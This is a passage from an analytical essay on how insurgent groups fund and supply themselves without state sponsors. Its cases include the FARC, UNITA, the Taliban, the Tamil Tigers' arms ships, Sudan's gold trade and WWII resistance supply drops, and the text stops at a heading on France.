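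That year the home minister, Amit Shah, promised to end the insurgency by the end of March 2026. In May 2025 security forces killed the party's general secretary, known as Basavaraju, in Abujhmad, a forested hill area that the Indian state had never fully surveyed. In October another senior leader surrendered with about 60 others, and in November police killed Madvi Hidma, the best-known field commander.

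The government says it met its deadline. IANS's *‘No Naxal-affected district left’* (2026) reports Prime Minister Narendra Modi's claim in October 2026 that no district was still affected by March. IANS's *PM Modi's year-end card hails 'zero' Maoist-affected districts after 60-year wait* (2026) describes a social media post on 6 December in which he repeated the figure of zero. The claim needs some caution because the government itself decides which districts count as affected, and because Srivastava still described the goal as "well within reach" in June, three months after the deadline. But the loss of so many leaders in one year leaves little doubt that the insurgency has collapsed as a serious military force.

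The forest had hardly changed, but the state had moved into it. Police built fortified camps deep inside the rebel areas, so patrols no longer had to march in from distant bases along paths the rebels could mine. Roads and phone masts followed the camps. The police also recruited local tribespeople and former Maoists, who spoke the languages and knew the paths. Satellite links, sniper rifles and air ambulances helped, but they didn't enable outsiders to tell rebels from farmers.

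Surrender also became attractive. Srivastava reports that senior members could get up to 500,000 rupees, plus 10,000 a month for three years and help with housing and work. The cash comes to as much as 860,000 rupees, a large sum in a poor district. Radio stations broadcast stories in tribal languages about people who had accepted the offer. Each person who surrendered could also tell the police who was still in the forest.

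The party had been declining for other reasons. Police in Andhra Pradesh had driven it out of its strongest state in the 2000s, most of its leaders were old, and few educated young people were joining. A base abroad might have kept Basavaraju and some other leaders alive, but it would not have made up for the lack of recruits. The campaign also had victims who were not rebels, and human rights activists accuse the police of counting some dead villagers as Maoists.

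### Are refuges disappearing?

The political scientist James Scott thought that places like Abujhmad were disappearing. *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009) describes how, for centuries, people moved into the highlands of South-East Asia to escape taxes, conscription and slavery. Scott argues that they could do this because moving soldiers and grain over steep ground took more resources than the hills were worth to the lowland kingdoms. The argument no longer holds after about 1945, because all-weather roads, aircraft and modern communications made the hills easier to control, and states could govern places they had previously only claimed.

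India's campaign fits this argument well, but Lyall and Wilson's figures make it harder to extend to war. Since 1945, governments that used more than 25 helicopters against insurgents won only 4 of 32 wars, while those with fewer or none won 41 of 103, even though helicopters should have done more than almost anything else to open up mountains and forests. Armies may send helicopters mainly to the hardest wars, which would make them look useless, but the link held when Lyall and Wilson allowed for other factors. The link also fits their argument that mechanised armies learn too little about local people.

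Scott could reply that a state needs more than helicopter raids to govern a valley. It needs a road, a police post and residents who will talk to officials, and India took decades to put these in place. Rebels also need less from a refuge than Scott's hill peoples, who had to stay out of reach of taxes for generations. A guerrilla band only has to keep moving and avoid discovery for a few weeks at a time. Some rough country will probably still allow that, especially where the state is poor or its police are hated. Small drones with heat-sensing cameras make hiding harder, because even poor armies can afford to keep them over a forest every night.

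## Can drugs, minerals or emigrants' money replace a state sponsor?

Rebels hiding in a forest still need cartridges and medicine, and without a state sponsor they must raise the money themselves. The Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC), a Marxist guerrilla army, lived in remote parts of Colombia from the 1960s without seriously threatening the government. Around 1981 it began to make money from cocaine, and by 2001 it had about 17,000 members. By 2007 its membership had fallen to about 8,000, although Colombia was still exporting huge amounts of cocaine.

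Money from drugs, minerals or emigrants can pay for most of what a state sponsor provides, but nearly all of it comes from abroad, and rebels usually have to spend much of it there too.

### From a coca field to a rifle

The FARC first made money from cocaine by taxing the traders who bought coca paste, a crude extract that farmers made from the leaves. Later some units traded paste themselves, and others charged smugglers for the use of airstrips. This table shows how money from coca paid for weapons.

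| Step | What the rebels do | What they need from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Tax the crop or mine | Take a share from growers, miners or traders | Nothing directly, but the goods have little value without foreign buyers |
| Move the goods | Carry them out, or charge smugglers for safe passage | A border crossing, port or airstrip, and officials who take bribes or look away |
| Sell them | Deal with traffickers or brokers | Buyers, and often a refiner who hides where the goods came from |
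| Bank the proceeds | Use couriers, money changers or front companies | A bank or money changer, unless they keep everything in cash |
| Buy arms | Pay a dealer | A supplier, and often papers from a government that poses as the buyer |
| Bring the arms in | Use a road, boat or aircraft | A border crossing, port or airstrip again |

In 1999 the FARC got about 10,000 assault rifles from Jordan, which thought it was selling them to the Peruvian army. Peru's intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, had arranged the deal, and a cargo plane dropped the rifles by parachute over the Colombian jungle. The FARC could also capture rifles or buy them from corrupt soldiers in Colombia, but it was unlikely to get that many this way.

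### How the FARC shrank

Coca cultivation in Colombia more than quadrupled between 1993 and 2000, according to RAND, and the FARC grew with it. The group bought better weapons, kidnapped people for ransom and controlled a large zone the government had left to it during peace talks.

From 2000 the United States greatly increased its aid to the Colombian government under Plan Colombia, which eventually included at least $4.9 billion in military support. The army and police grew from 279,000 to 415,000 people, and their numerical advantage over the FARC rose from about 16 to 1 to about 52 to 1 by 2007. More than 3,900 guerrillas turned themselves in between the start of 2007 and some time in 2008, and the defence minister said that many had served for 15 to 20 years.

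The cocaine trade survived all this. *Plan Colombia*, an audit by the US Congress's watchdog, GAO (2009), concluded that the programme had improved security but had not fully met its goals for reducing drugs. Colombia still supplied 90% of the cocaine in the United States, according to an account of the audit by the news site Colombia Reports. RAND thinks that the FARC's own income fell, which is plausible, since rebels who live by taxing a crop have to hold the land where it grows, and the army was pushing the FARC out of the places where it collected taxes.

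The membership figures come from the Colombian government, which had reason to exaggerate the FARC's decline. In those years soldiers also murdered thousands of civilians and reported them as dead guerrillas. But veterans deserted and the FARC lost territory, which is consistent with a real decline.

The FARC survived for half a century without coming close to taking power. In 2016 it signed a peace agreement that guaranteed it ten seats in Congress for two terms, but some of its units rejected the deal and stayed in the cocaine trade.

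### Angola's diamonds

UNITA tried to replace its sponsors with diamonds. South Africa withdrew from Angola's war after a settlement in 1988, and American aid ended in the early 1990s. UNITA's leader, Jonas Savimbi, lost an election in 1992, went back to war and seized the diamond fields of the Cuango valley in the north-east. Global Witness, a campaign group, estimated that UNITA earned $3.7 billion from diamonds between 1992 and 1998. That is more than $500 million a year, perhaps ten times annual American aid at its peak.

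RAND describes UNITA as let down by its sponsors. That fits the Cold War better than the 1990s, when UNITA bought artillery and armoured vehicles with diamond money and fought much like a regular army.

UNITA still needed neighbours to get the diamonds out and the weapons in. Its main route ran through Zaire, whose president, Mobutu Sese Seko, was an old ally. In 1997 Laurent Kabila overthrew Mobutu with the Angolan government's help. In 1998 the UN Security Council banned trade in Angolan diamonds that lacked a government certificate. A UN panel reported in 2000 that the presidents of Togo and Burkina Faso had helped UNITA trade diamonds and obtain arms. Both denied it.

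The Angolan army captured Savimbi's headquarters in late 1999 and killed him in February 2002. UNITA signed a ceasefire six weeks later.

Sanctions probably made UNITA's trade more expensive, but they are unlikely to have been the main cause of its defeat. UNITA bought heavy weapons despite a UN arms embargo imposed in 1993. The loss of Zaire did more obvious harm, and so did the government's oil revenue, which paid for a large rearmament before the 1999 offensive. Diamonds kept UNITA fighting for about ten years after the Cold War, but the government's oil was worth more and could be sold legally.

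### How much did opium pay the Taliban?

The Taliban taxed opium farmers, usually in the name of a 10% religious tithe, and also charged heroin laboratories and traffickers. In 2017 the American commander in Afghanistan, General John Nicholson, said drugs brought the Taliban about $200 million a year, some 60% of their income. David Mansfield, a researcher who has studied Afghan opium since the 1990s, put the figure in the tens of millions.

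The gap comes largely from assumptions about who paid and how much. The UN valued the record harvest of 2017 at about $1.4 billion at the farm:

- If the Taliban had taxed every field at 10%, they would have collected $140 million.
- If they had reached two-thirds of the fields and farmers had paid 4%, they would have collected about $37 million.

Taxes on laboratories and smugglers would come on top of either figure, and nobody outside the movement knows how much they raised.

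American aircraft bombed about 200 suspected laboratories from late 2017, with no visible effect on the Taliban's ability to fight. One would expect this if Mansfield was right, since the Taliban also taxed fuel, cigarettes and other goods crossing the borders from Iran and Pakistan. In 2022, after taking power, they banned opium, and by the UN's measure the area under poppies fell by 95% in a year. Opium helped them through a long war, but they also had refuge in Pakistan, so their victory is weak evidence of what drug money can do by itself.

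### Money from emigrants

According to Byman and colleagues, emigrants give because they care about the homeland, and often because they feel guilty about being safe. They seldom try to run the war, and they don't abandon the rebels when two governments make peace. Some movements use threats to collect money when sympathy runs short. This funding is vulnerable because the country where the emigrants live can police the fundraising. Byman and colleagues also expect donations to shrink where emigrants assimilate.

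The Provisional IRA's main source of money was crime in Ireland, not its American supporters. A British parliamentary committee estimated in 2002 that the IRA needed about £1.5 million a year to run and could raise £5 million to £8 million, largely through smuggling and other crime. Noraid, a New York charity founded in 1970, sent several million dollars over the next two decades, officially for prisoners' families. The emigrants' guns may have mattered more than their money. A network in New York sent the IRA a couple of thousand weapons before the FBI broke it up in 1981, a few years before Libya's shipments.

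Emigrants were essential to the Kosovo Liberation Army. Albanians in Switzerland, Germany and the United States gave to a fund called Homeland Calling. Florin Krasniqi, a Brooklyn roofer, bought powerful long-range rifles legally in American shops and flew them to Albania as hunting equipment. The movement was also lucky that Albania's government collapsed in 1997 and crowds looted more than half a million weapons from army depots. As a result, a donation bought far more rifles than it would have a year earlier.

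That money helped a few hundred fighters become an army within about two years. But a Serbian offensive drove them back in the summer of 1998, and Serbian forces left Kosovo only after NATO's 78-day bombing campaign in 1999.

The IRA and the Tamil Tigers both raised money from emigrants, and the Tigers had their own ships to carry what it bought, but RAND doubts that the money brought either group closer to a good result. In RAND's counts, insurgents with only non-state support won four times and lost five, which is consistent with a true victory rate of about 19% to 73%. That range includes the 66% rate for insurgents with state support but not the 8% rate for those with no support. Help from emigrants and other private backers therefore looks better than no help, but the counts can't show whether it is worse than a state's. They are also of little use for judging income from cocaine or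 diamonds, since a drug buyer is a customer and not a supporter.

### Longer wars

Most statistics on contraband concern how long wars last. Fearon (2004), in *Why Do Some Civil Wars Last So Much Longer than Others?*, examined 128 civil wars between 1945 and 1999 and found 17 in which the rebels relied heavily on contraband such as opium, diamonds or coca. Those wars had an estimated median length of 28.1 years, compared with 6.0 for the rest. After Fearon allowed for other features, such as whether a war began with a coup, contraband wars lasted about 2.6 times as long as the others.

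The 28 years is partly an extrapolation, because ten of the 17 wars were still going on and Fearon had to estimate when they would end. The estimated mean of 48 years is nearly as long as the whole period the data cover. Fearon calls the evidence tentative and suggests that causation could run the other way, because any rebel group that survives long enough may eventually go into drugs, as the FARC did after nearly 20 years of fighting. Even so, Ross (2006) found in *A Closer Look*, a review of research on natural resources and conflict, that contraband was the only resource measure with a robust link to how long wars last.

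In Fearon's explanation, a temporarily weak government might offer the rebels control of their region, but both sides know it will be tempted to take the region back when it recovers. The rebels therefore keep fighting while they still can. If the region has diamonds, the government has more reason to break its word, and the rebels have an income while they fight.

How rebels earn the money also matters. *Rebel Natural Resource Exploitation and Conflict Duration* (Conrad, Greene and colleagues, 2019) separates extortion, in which rebels take a share from producers, from smuggling, in which they move the goods. Wars lasted significantly longer only when the rebels smuggled. The researchers think this is because an army can occupy a mine more easily than a smuggling network. Smugglers can change routes, switch from diamonds to drugs and bring weapons back along the same routes. When French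 and African troops recaptured northern Mali in 2013, the local branch of al-Qaeda moved its smuggling elsewhere. Conrad and colleagues expect smuggling to help rebels avoid destruction, but not to help them win.

### Recruits who come for the money

Easy money may also attract worse recruits. The political scientist Jeremy Weinstein argues in *Resources and the Information Problem in Rebel Recruitment* that a group with cash to hand out attracts opportunists, who care little about its long-term aims. A poor group can offer only promises, so the people who join tend to believe in the cause. The introduction to his book *Inside Rebellion* (2006) describes villages in Uganda where councils found recruits for the rebels, kept out thieves and reported misbehaving fighters to their commanders.

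*Handling and Manhandling Civilians in Civil War* (Humphreys and Weinstein, 2006) compared fighting units in Sierra Leone, where rebels mined diamonds. Units that attracted recruits with material rewards abused civilians more, as did units that were ethnically mixed or had no way of punishing their members.

Relying on paid recruits does not clearly make rebels more likely to lose. Among groups active between 1989 and 2011, those that recruited mainly with ideas were no more likely to win or get a settlement than those that recruited mainly with rewards. The rebels' military strength was a better predictor of the outcome, and money can buy some of that strength.

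Some rebels with income from drugs, minerals or emigrants have won, but their victories are hard to credit to that income. Charles Taylor sold Liberian timber, iron ore and diamonds during the war that made him president in 1997, but he also had help from Libya, Burkina Faso and Ivory Coast. The Taliban and the Kosovo Liberation Army had foreign help too. UNITA came closest to replacing its sponsors with income from a commodity, but it lost its war.

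### Gold in Sudan

In Sudan, it can be hard to tell a customer from a sponsor. Since April 2023 the army has been fighting the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary force that used to work for the state, and both sides sell gold. The army's areas produced gold worth about $1.6 billion in 2024 and the RSF's areas about half as much, according to *How is the war in Sudan being funded?* (2026), an article on the military news site Warsight. The RSF has also looted gum arabic, a tree resin used in soft drinks, and charged its traders.

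These figures are uncertain. CSIS's *New Approaches to Address the Role of Gold in Sudan's Civil War* estimates that 74.6 tons were mined in 2025, which would be worth about $8 billion at that year's average price of around $3,400 an ounce. Emirati officials put the trade at just over $1 billion. Between 50% and 70% of the gold leaves the country illegally, and miners and middlemen keep some of the value. The Sentry (2026), an investigative group, puts Sudan's conflict gold at "over $200 million per year", perhaps because it counts a narrower part of the trade.

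Kadlec (2026), in *Why Conflict Gold Sanctions Fail*, follows the RSF's gold to market:

1. Miners working by hand dig it in areas that the RSF controls.
2. Militias and middlemen take it overland to Chad, Libya or Egypt.
3. Small smelters there melt it down and give it papers that show another origin.
4. It flies to Dubai, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), where refiners mix it with gold from elsewhere. The country takes in about 700 tons of African gold a year.
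5. Companies linked to the RSF receive the proceeds and buy equipment.

The UAE is also the RSF's main foreign backer and the source of its armoured vehicles, according to Kadlec and many others. The UAE denies this. If Kadlec is right, the RSF's gold has not replaced a sponsor, because the RSF sells its gold through the country that sponsors it. The army depends on the UAE gold market too. Ayin Network's *Sudan's Lead Gold Producer and the UAE* (2026) reports that a Dubai-based company owns what is often called the largest gold mine in army territory, and that most of the mine's gold goes to the UAE, which the army accuses of arming the RSF. The company denies any connection to the Emirati government or to military funding.

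The United States sanctioned seven UAE companies tied to the RSF's commander in January 2025, and the European Union banned Sudanese gold on 13 July 2026. CSIS sees no sign that either measure has disrupted the gold trade. Kadlec thinks that cutting the Dubai refiners off from dollar banking would work, but that Western governments are unwilling to damage their relations with the UAE.

Gold also helps with recruitment. *Greed and Economic Desperation Are Fueling Sudan’s Civil War* (2026), a Jacobin opinion article, argues that the militias can pay far more than any civilian job. But the Warsight article calls foreign support the decisive factor in the war. An outside state can supply drones and air defences, which the militias can buy with gold only if someone is willing to sell.

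### What the money is worth without foreign buyers

Suppose a valley produces ten tons of coca paste a year and the rebels charge traders $100 a kilo. They collect $1 million. If they spend $1,500 a year on each of 400 fighters, they have $400,000 left for weapons. Now suppose no one outside the country can buy cocaine. The farmers could still grow coca, but the traders would stop coming and the rebels would lose that income. Without foreign buyers, rough diamonds would also lose their value, and gold would be worth only what people in the country would exchange for it.

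Collier and colleagues find that civil wars become shorter when the prices of a country's main exports fall. A likely reason is that the rebels' income falls too.

If there were nowhere to emigrate to, rebels would get no money from emigrants. They could still raise money locally by taxing food and shops, robbing banks and kidnapping the rich. The IRA mostly lived on such money, and the FARC also raised a good deal of it. It can feed and pay fighters, but rebels could spend it only on what people inside the country made, stole or already had.

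## Why were the Tamil Tigers destroyed in 2009?

For about 15 years the Tamil Tigers bought weapons abroad with money from emigrants and carried them to Sri Lanka in their own ships. The Sri Lankan navy sank eight of those ships in 2006 and 2007, and by May 2009 the army had killed the Tigers' leader and most of his commanders. The war is a good test of whether money can sustain an insurgency that has no friendly state and no open supply route, although the Tigers had several other setbacks in the same years.

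### India's help and how it ended

The Tigers, formally the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam (LTTE), wanted a separate state in the north and east of Sri Lanka for the Tamils, who make up less than a fifth of the country's population. Governments elected by the Sinhalese majority had cut Tamils' access to universities and state jobs. Velupillai Prabhakaran founded the group in 1976, and full-scale war began in 1983.

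The Indian state of Tamil Nadu, home to tens of millions of Tamils, lies across a narrow strait from Sri Lanka. The Tigers took refuge there, and Indian intelligence trained and supplied them, according to Mapping Militants, a database of armed groups. Small boats carried supplies across the strait. Povlock (2011), in *A Guerilla War At Sea*, writes that the Sri Lankan navy's faster boats caught many of these boats, so in 1984 the Tigers formed a naval wing, the Sea Tigers.

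In 1987 India also rescued the Tigers from a Sri Lankan offensive. India sent aid by sea, and the day after the Sri Lankan navy turned the boats back, Indian aircraft intervened. Sri Lanka's president called off the offensive under Indian pressure and accepted Indian troops as peacekeepers. The Tigers refused to disarm and fought the Indian troops until they left in 1990. During that fighting the Tigers still had help from Indian intelligence, and eventually from the Sri Lankan government, which had tired of the Indian army.

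In May 1991 a Tiger suicide bomber killed Rajiv Gandhi, the former prime minister who had sent Indian troops to Sri Lanka. Support for the Tigers in Tamil Nadu fell sharply, and Indian security forces pursued their networks there. The Tigers had to move much of their organisation to northern Sri Lanka, according to the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank. They had just outlasted India's army, so India did not turn against them because they were failing.

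### Money and ships instead of a sponsor

By 2001, war had driven some 600,000 to 800,000 people abroad, about a quarter of Sri Lanka's Tamils. *Sri Lanka: Funding the "Final War"* (Human Rights Watch, 2006) cites experts who thought that 80–90% of the Tigers' military budget came from overseas by the mid-1990s, including business profits. Many emigrants gave gladly because they had seen soldiers abuse Tamils, but others paid out of fear. Collectors raising money for a "final war" in late 2005 and early 2006 typically asked Canadian families for 2,500 to 5,000 Canadian dollars. They told some people who refused that they would not be able to visit relatives in Sri Lanka.

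Estimates of the total differ more than tenfold:

- In 1999 a source in a Sri Lankan embassy put worldwide collections at about $2 million a month, or $24 million a year, according to Open's *Tiger Terrain*.
- US Embassy in Colombo's *cable 04COLOMBO2002* (2004) gives a Canadian estimate of $10 million to $20 million a year from Canada alone.
- Associated Press' *LTTE Raises $300m Through Fake Charities* (2007) reports an estimate by Jane's, a defence publisher, of up to $300 million a year, including smuggling.

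Divided among 800,000 emigrants, including children, $24 million would be $30 each and $300 million would be $375 each. It is hard to believe that donations alone reached $300 million, since about 150,000 of the emigrants were in India and many of those were poor. But even $24 million would buy a lot of ammunition.

The Tigers' arms buyer, known as KP, bought weapons abroad, and a fleet of cargo ships called the Sea Pigeons carried them. The ships stored the weapons at sea, far from Sri Lanka. When the Sea Tigers could protect a delivery, a ship came closer and smaller craft took the cargo ashore. Sri Lanka's navy could rarely stop these deliveries. It occasionally sank arms ships, including one in 1996 and two in 2003 according to ASEAN Regional Forum's *Maritime security* (2009), but between 1990 and 2002 it lost a third to a half of its own vessels.

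The Tigers moved from small guerrilla attacks to large, sustained campaigns without a sanctuary next door. In 1990 the political scientist Bard O'Neill, whom RAND quotes, had thought they would struggle to do this. In April 2000 they captured Elephant Pass, the main army base guarding the Jaffna peninsula, and after a ceasefire in 2002 they governed large parts of the north and east. For a decade, emigrants' money and a private fleet had replaced most of what India once gave them, but not its protection.

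### How the navy found the ships

The ceasefire broke down in 2006, and the navy began to hunt the warehouses themselves. Roberts (2016), in *The Sri Lankan Insurgency*, a doctoral thesis by a former British officer who had advised the Sri Lankan forces, describes the method, as does Balachandran (2017), in *How the US Helped Destroy LTTE Floating Armories*, which summarises a book by a former head of the navy. An attack went roughly like this:

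1. Intelligence officers learned a ship's name, cargo and crew, and when and where it had sailed. Some of this came from Sri Lankan agents abroad and some from a Tiger defector. Povlock calls Indian intelligence essential.
2. The navy worked out where the ship was likely to be. In 2007 it also asked the United States for satellite images. American officials first wanted assurances that it would not attack innocent ships.
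3. Old patrol vessels went out to wait near the equator, where the sea is calm. They avoided foreign ports, where someone might warn the Tigers, and leased fishing boats brought them fuel, water and food.
4. The patrol vessels hailed the suspect ship. The Tigers' ships flew no flag, and the navy maintained that they fired first, which let it claim self-defence.
5. The patrol vessels had no heavy guns or anti-ship missiles, so they used whatever weapons they had, including army mortars. Commandos also approached in rubber boats and fired rocket-propelled grenades.

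The navy sank the first ship on 17 September 2006, about 220 km from Sri Lanka. It sank three more in February and March 2007, up to almost 1,700 km away. It sank the last four in September and October 2007, about 2,600 km away towards Indonesia and Australia.

It is unclear how much the satellite images helped. Balachandran reports that an American sighting led to the September attack, but Roberts says that the images usually arrived more than a week late. By September the navy had sunk four ships, apparently without the images.

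The open ocean had given the Tigers a sanctuary with no host government to control, expel or protect them. When France bombed a Tunisian village in 1958, it faced a crisis at the United Nations. Roberts says Sri Lanka's sinking of the Tigers' ships arguably broke international law, yet no one but the Tigers complained.

### What the Tigers ran short of

One ship, the *Koshia*, carried 29,000 artillery shells, enough for the Tigers to fire 500 a day for about two months. They relied on heavy shelling to make up for having fewer soldiers, and a former army commander thought artillery and mortars caused more than half of his side's casualties. The ships also carried explosives, radars, torpedoes and light aircraft.

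Povlock says the Tigers had large stores on land but could no longer replace shells and mortar rounds as they used them. The head of the navy called the sinkings a major turning point in the war, though he had an obvious interest in thinking so. Tiger finance and logistics officers whom Roberts interviewed said fighting equipment never ran out, but they also had a motive, since this put the blame on a dead leader. The Tigers still had artillery in their last enclave in 2009, so they probably had to ration shells but did not run out.

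The Tigers captured arms as well as shipping them in. In ABC Radio Australia's *Jane's Editor interviewed by Australian Broadcasting Corporation on Intelligence Report on LTTE* (2007), the editor says that they took most of their weapons from Sri Lankan forces, often by raiding bases. But they could do that only while they were winning, so losing their ships hurt them more once the army stopped losing bases.

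The order of events also shows that the sinkings were not the whole cause. The dates in this table come from Povlock and Roberts.

| Period | At sea | On land |
|---|---|---|
| August–September 2006 | Navy sinks the first ship on 17 September | Army takes Sampur, near the port of Trincomalee, on 4 September |
| January–July 2007 | Navy sinks three more | Army takes the rest of the east by 11 July |
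| September–October 2007 | Navy sinks the last four | Army moves troops north |
| 2008 | Four battles with the Sea Tigers, down from 21 in 2006 | Army advances through the north-west |
| January–May 2009 | Army takes the last Sea Tiger base in February | Army takes the Tigers' capital, Kilinochchi, in January and the last pocket in May |

The Tigers lost Sampur before they lost any ships that year, and they lost the whole east while half their fleet was still afloat. The shortage could have mattered much more in the north, where the heaviest fighting came after the last ship was sunk.

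### What else went wrong

In 2004 the Tigers' eastern commander, known as Colonel Karuna, broke away with up to 6,000 fighters. His men later harassed the Tigers, helped the police identify them and gave the navy information about the arms ships. The split and the help his men gave probably explain the Tigers' rapid loss of the east better than events at sea do.

The army also became much bigger. Roberts reports that it had about 60 infantry battalions in 2006 and added 100 more, some 121,000 men, by 2009. In earlier offensives it had taken ground and then moved on, which let the Tigers return. Now it had enough men to hold what it took and attack on several fronts, and it kept fighting through the monsoon. Four-man teams worked just ahead of the main force and found the Tigers before they could ambush it.

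Foreign governments helped pay for this. China gave $1 billion in aid, including advanced weapons and aircraft, and Pakistan supplied rocket launchers. The United States provided the satellite images in 2007 but stopped direct military aid that year over human rights. When the International Monetary Fund delayed a loan in 2009, Libya lent Sri Lanka $500 million. The Tigers were losing their supplies just as the government was gaining powerful sponsors, so the war can't show how they would have done against a government without any.

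Canada and the European Union listed the Tigers as a terrorist organization in 2006, which made raising money harder and riskier. The listings do not seem to have stopped it, because Jane's made its estimate of $300 million after the listings, and Roberts's sources say that donations kept coming.

Prabhakaran's own decisions did the Tigers a great deal of damage. They enforced a boycott of the 2005 presidential election in the north, and Mahinda Rajapaksa, who went on to destroy them, won by a narrow margin. When the war resumed, Prabhakaran tried to hold territory. The Tigers could have gone back to ambushes when they were short of shells, as they had done before, but according to one of Roberts's sources he insisted that they could manage without heavy weapons, "like Russians at Moscow". This let the army use its superior firepower against fixed positions. The government claimed to have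 killed 22,000 Tigers and lost about 5,300 soldiers, though the 22,000 could include civilians.

The government was also willing to accept an enormous number of civilian deaths. As the Tigers retreated, they took large numbers of civilians with them as human shields, hoping the danger to civilians would bring foreign pressure for a truce. The army kept shelling, and a panel appointed by the UN secretary-general concluded in 2011 that as many as 40,000 civilians may have died in the final months. The government kept independent reporters away from the front and rejected every call for a ceasefire. Indian pressure had been enough to stop an offensive in 1987, but in 2009 no government that could have stopped the army wanted to save the Tigers, and the Tigers' money could not buy that support.

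Nobody can say which of these causes was decisive, because they all came within about five years. The Tigers might have survived the loss of the ships if they had returned to guerrilla war, or the loss of the east if they had kept the ships. The war shows that a rich insurgency can last many years without a sponsor while its supply route is open. It is weaker evidence that closing the route was enough to destroy the Tigers.

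### RAND's forecast

RAND finished its study in mid-2009, just after Prabhakaran's death, and doubted that the war was over. It gave the government only a slightly better chance of completely defeating the insurgency than of eventually losing or accepting an inconclusive settlement. It thought the most likely course was five to ten more years of negotiations, amnesties and political engagement, with at least one extremist splinter group or some dormant cells. These groups might restart a full insurgency if the government failed to address Tamil grievances and provide security.

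Little of this happened. The government never negotiated a treaty with the Tigers, who had no leadership left to sign one. It held talks with the main Tamil party in 2011, but they failed. It sent around 12,000 former fighters through "rehabilitation" camps and released most of them, which was the closest it came to the predicted amnesty. Roberts found no significant return of violence by 2016, and RAND's ten-year period ended in 2019 without a new Tamil insurgency. In 2014 the army killed three men whom it accused of trying to revive the Tigers, but no campaign followed.

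The grievances remained but the war did not restart, so they can't have been enough on their own. RAND based its forecast partly on how long past insurgencies had taken to end, and many of those rebels had somewhere to recover. The Taliban could recover in Pakistan, but the Tigers' commanders died on a small strip of coast with the navy offshore. KP, who was abroad, declared himself leader, but Sri Lankan agents seized him in Malaysia in August 2009. Tamil emigrants could still have paid for a new war, but by 2013 they had turned to non-violent campaigning, according to Inter Press Service's *Four Years after a Tamil Defeat, the Diaspora Regroups* (2013).

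## What did Allied supplies do for resistance in occupied Europe?

Resistance groups in German-occupied Europe mostly depended on aircraft for supplies, because few operated next to a friendly country. Britain created the Special Operations Executive (SOE) in 1940 to support sabotage and revolt behind German lines. The United States set up a counterpart, the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), in 1942.

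The two agencies sent a great deal to some countries and very little to others, often for reasons of distance and strategy unrelated to the quality of the local fighters. This makes the war a better test of the effect of supplies than most cases of sponsorship. But the same governments were also sending armies into Europe, and resistance groups achieved most when those armies were close, so the contributions of supplies and armies are hard to separate.

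### How a supply drop worked

*The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the American official history, describes the usual procedure for flights from Britain in 1944:

1. An agent in the field, or the London staff responsible for that country, asked for a drop. SOE and OSS ranked the requests, and the air force decided which ones it could fly that night.
2. The BBC broadcast a code phrase that told the local group to expect an aircraft.
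3. A reception committee went to the chosen field. French groups usually sent 25 people for every 15 containers, which was one bomber's load.
4. The aircraft circled and flashed the letter of the day. The people below flashed the right reply and lit fires if they had not already done so.
5. The pilot came down to 700 feet or lower, slowed to about 130 miles an hour and made several runs to drop about three tons.
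6. The committee carried everything away before the Germans arrived.

Many supply flights failed for reasons other than enemy action. One American transport group failed to deliver on about 1,280 flights to the Balkans between March and October 1944, 661 times because of bad weather and 486 times because of problems with the reception on the ground. Outside help therefore required an organised group already in place and in radio contact.

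### Who got the arms

According to the American official history, the Allies flew 18,150 short tons (about 900 kg each) of supplies to Yugoslavia and 6,490 to Italy. The usual estimates are about 10,000 tons for France and only about 600 for Poland. Poland's main resistance force, the Home Army, had some 380,000 members at its peak, so Poland received about 1.6 kg for each of them. Yugoslavia received about 20 kg for each of the 800,000 or so people in Tito's army at the end of the war.

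Distance explains much of the gap. Möller (2000), in *The South African Air Force and the Warsaw airlift of 1944*, puts the round trip from southern Italy to Warsaw at 2,815 km. The bombers needed so much fuel that each could carry only about 1.8 tonnes of supplies, a third less than on flights to France. Even so, their fuel reserve was about 9%, compared with the normal 25%. The long flights over German territory also led to heavy losses, as the table shows. The first three rows come from the official history and the last from Möller.

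| Flights | Successful flights | Aircraft lost | Losses per 100 successful flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| To Yugoslavia and Albania | 9,111 | 25 | 0.3 |
| To France from Mediterranean bases | 1,129 | 9 | 0.8 |
| American special squadrons from Britain, mostly to France | 1,860 | 25 | 1.3 |
| Italy to Warsaw, August–September 1944 | 58 | 23 | 40 |

Allied priorities mattered as well as distance, and Yugoslavia shows how much they could change.

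### Yugoslavia

Germany and Italy invaded Yugoslavia in April 1941. Two rival movements resisted them: the Chetniks, mostly Serb royalists under Draža Mihailović, and the communist Partisans under Josip Broz Tito. Britain backed the Chetniks first but could send them very little. According to Ritchie's *Air Power and Special Operations*, transport aircraft could not reach Yugoslavia from Egypt with a full load. Four-engined bombers could, but the Royal Air Force wanted them for bombing Germany and hunting submarines. Until the spring of 1943, four bombers did nearly all the supply work for Yugoslavia and the other Mediterranean countries.

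When the Allies decided to invade Sicily and then Italy, Yugoslavia became more important to them because fighting there would tie down German troops nearby. In June 1943 Churchill wrote that supplying the resistance should have priority "even over the bombing of Germany". He wanted 500 tons a month by September, but for the rest of that year the Partisans and Mihailović's Chetniks together got an average of 45. Britain stopped supplying Mihailović in November, after Churchill's envoy, Fitzroy Maclean, reported that the Partisans were more numerous, fought the Germans more and held more useful territory.

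The Allies gained airfields in southern Italy, from which ordinary transport aircraft could reach all of Yugoslavia and land there. But deliveries averaged only 84 tons a month in early 1944, partly because too few people were there to receive them. In March, headquarters asked Major Owen Reed, the British liaison officer with the Partisans in Croatia, how many containers he could receive in one night. Reed had two radio operators and replied that mass drops would have to wait for more staff. From April to September, deliveries ran at 900 to 1,000 tons a month.

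By that time, Ritchie argues, the Partisans were already much the stronger of the two movements. Their largest force, in Croatia, had received at most one planeload a week in 1943, and Tito's men had relied mainly on weapons they took from the Italian army when Italy surrendered that September. Maclean's advice is therefore a clear example of the selection effect. The American official history nevertheless credits the flights with delivering the supplies "that made the difference between victory and defeat".

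The flights may have helped the Partisans most by evacuating people. In August and September 1944 aircraft took out 4,102 wounded Partisans, whom their comrades would otherwise have had to carry or leave to the Germans. The Germans had nearly captured Tito in an attack on his headquarters in May, and a Soviet aircraft flew him to Italy a few days later. Southern Italy had become a foreign sanctuary that the Partisans reached by air rather than over mountain passes.

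The Partisans still had the Red Army's help in driving the Germans out. Romania and Bulgaria changed sides in late August and early September 1944 as the Red Army advanced. The Germans began withdrawing their exposed forces, and Soviet and Partisan troops took Belgrade together in October.

### France

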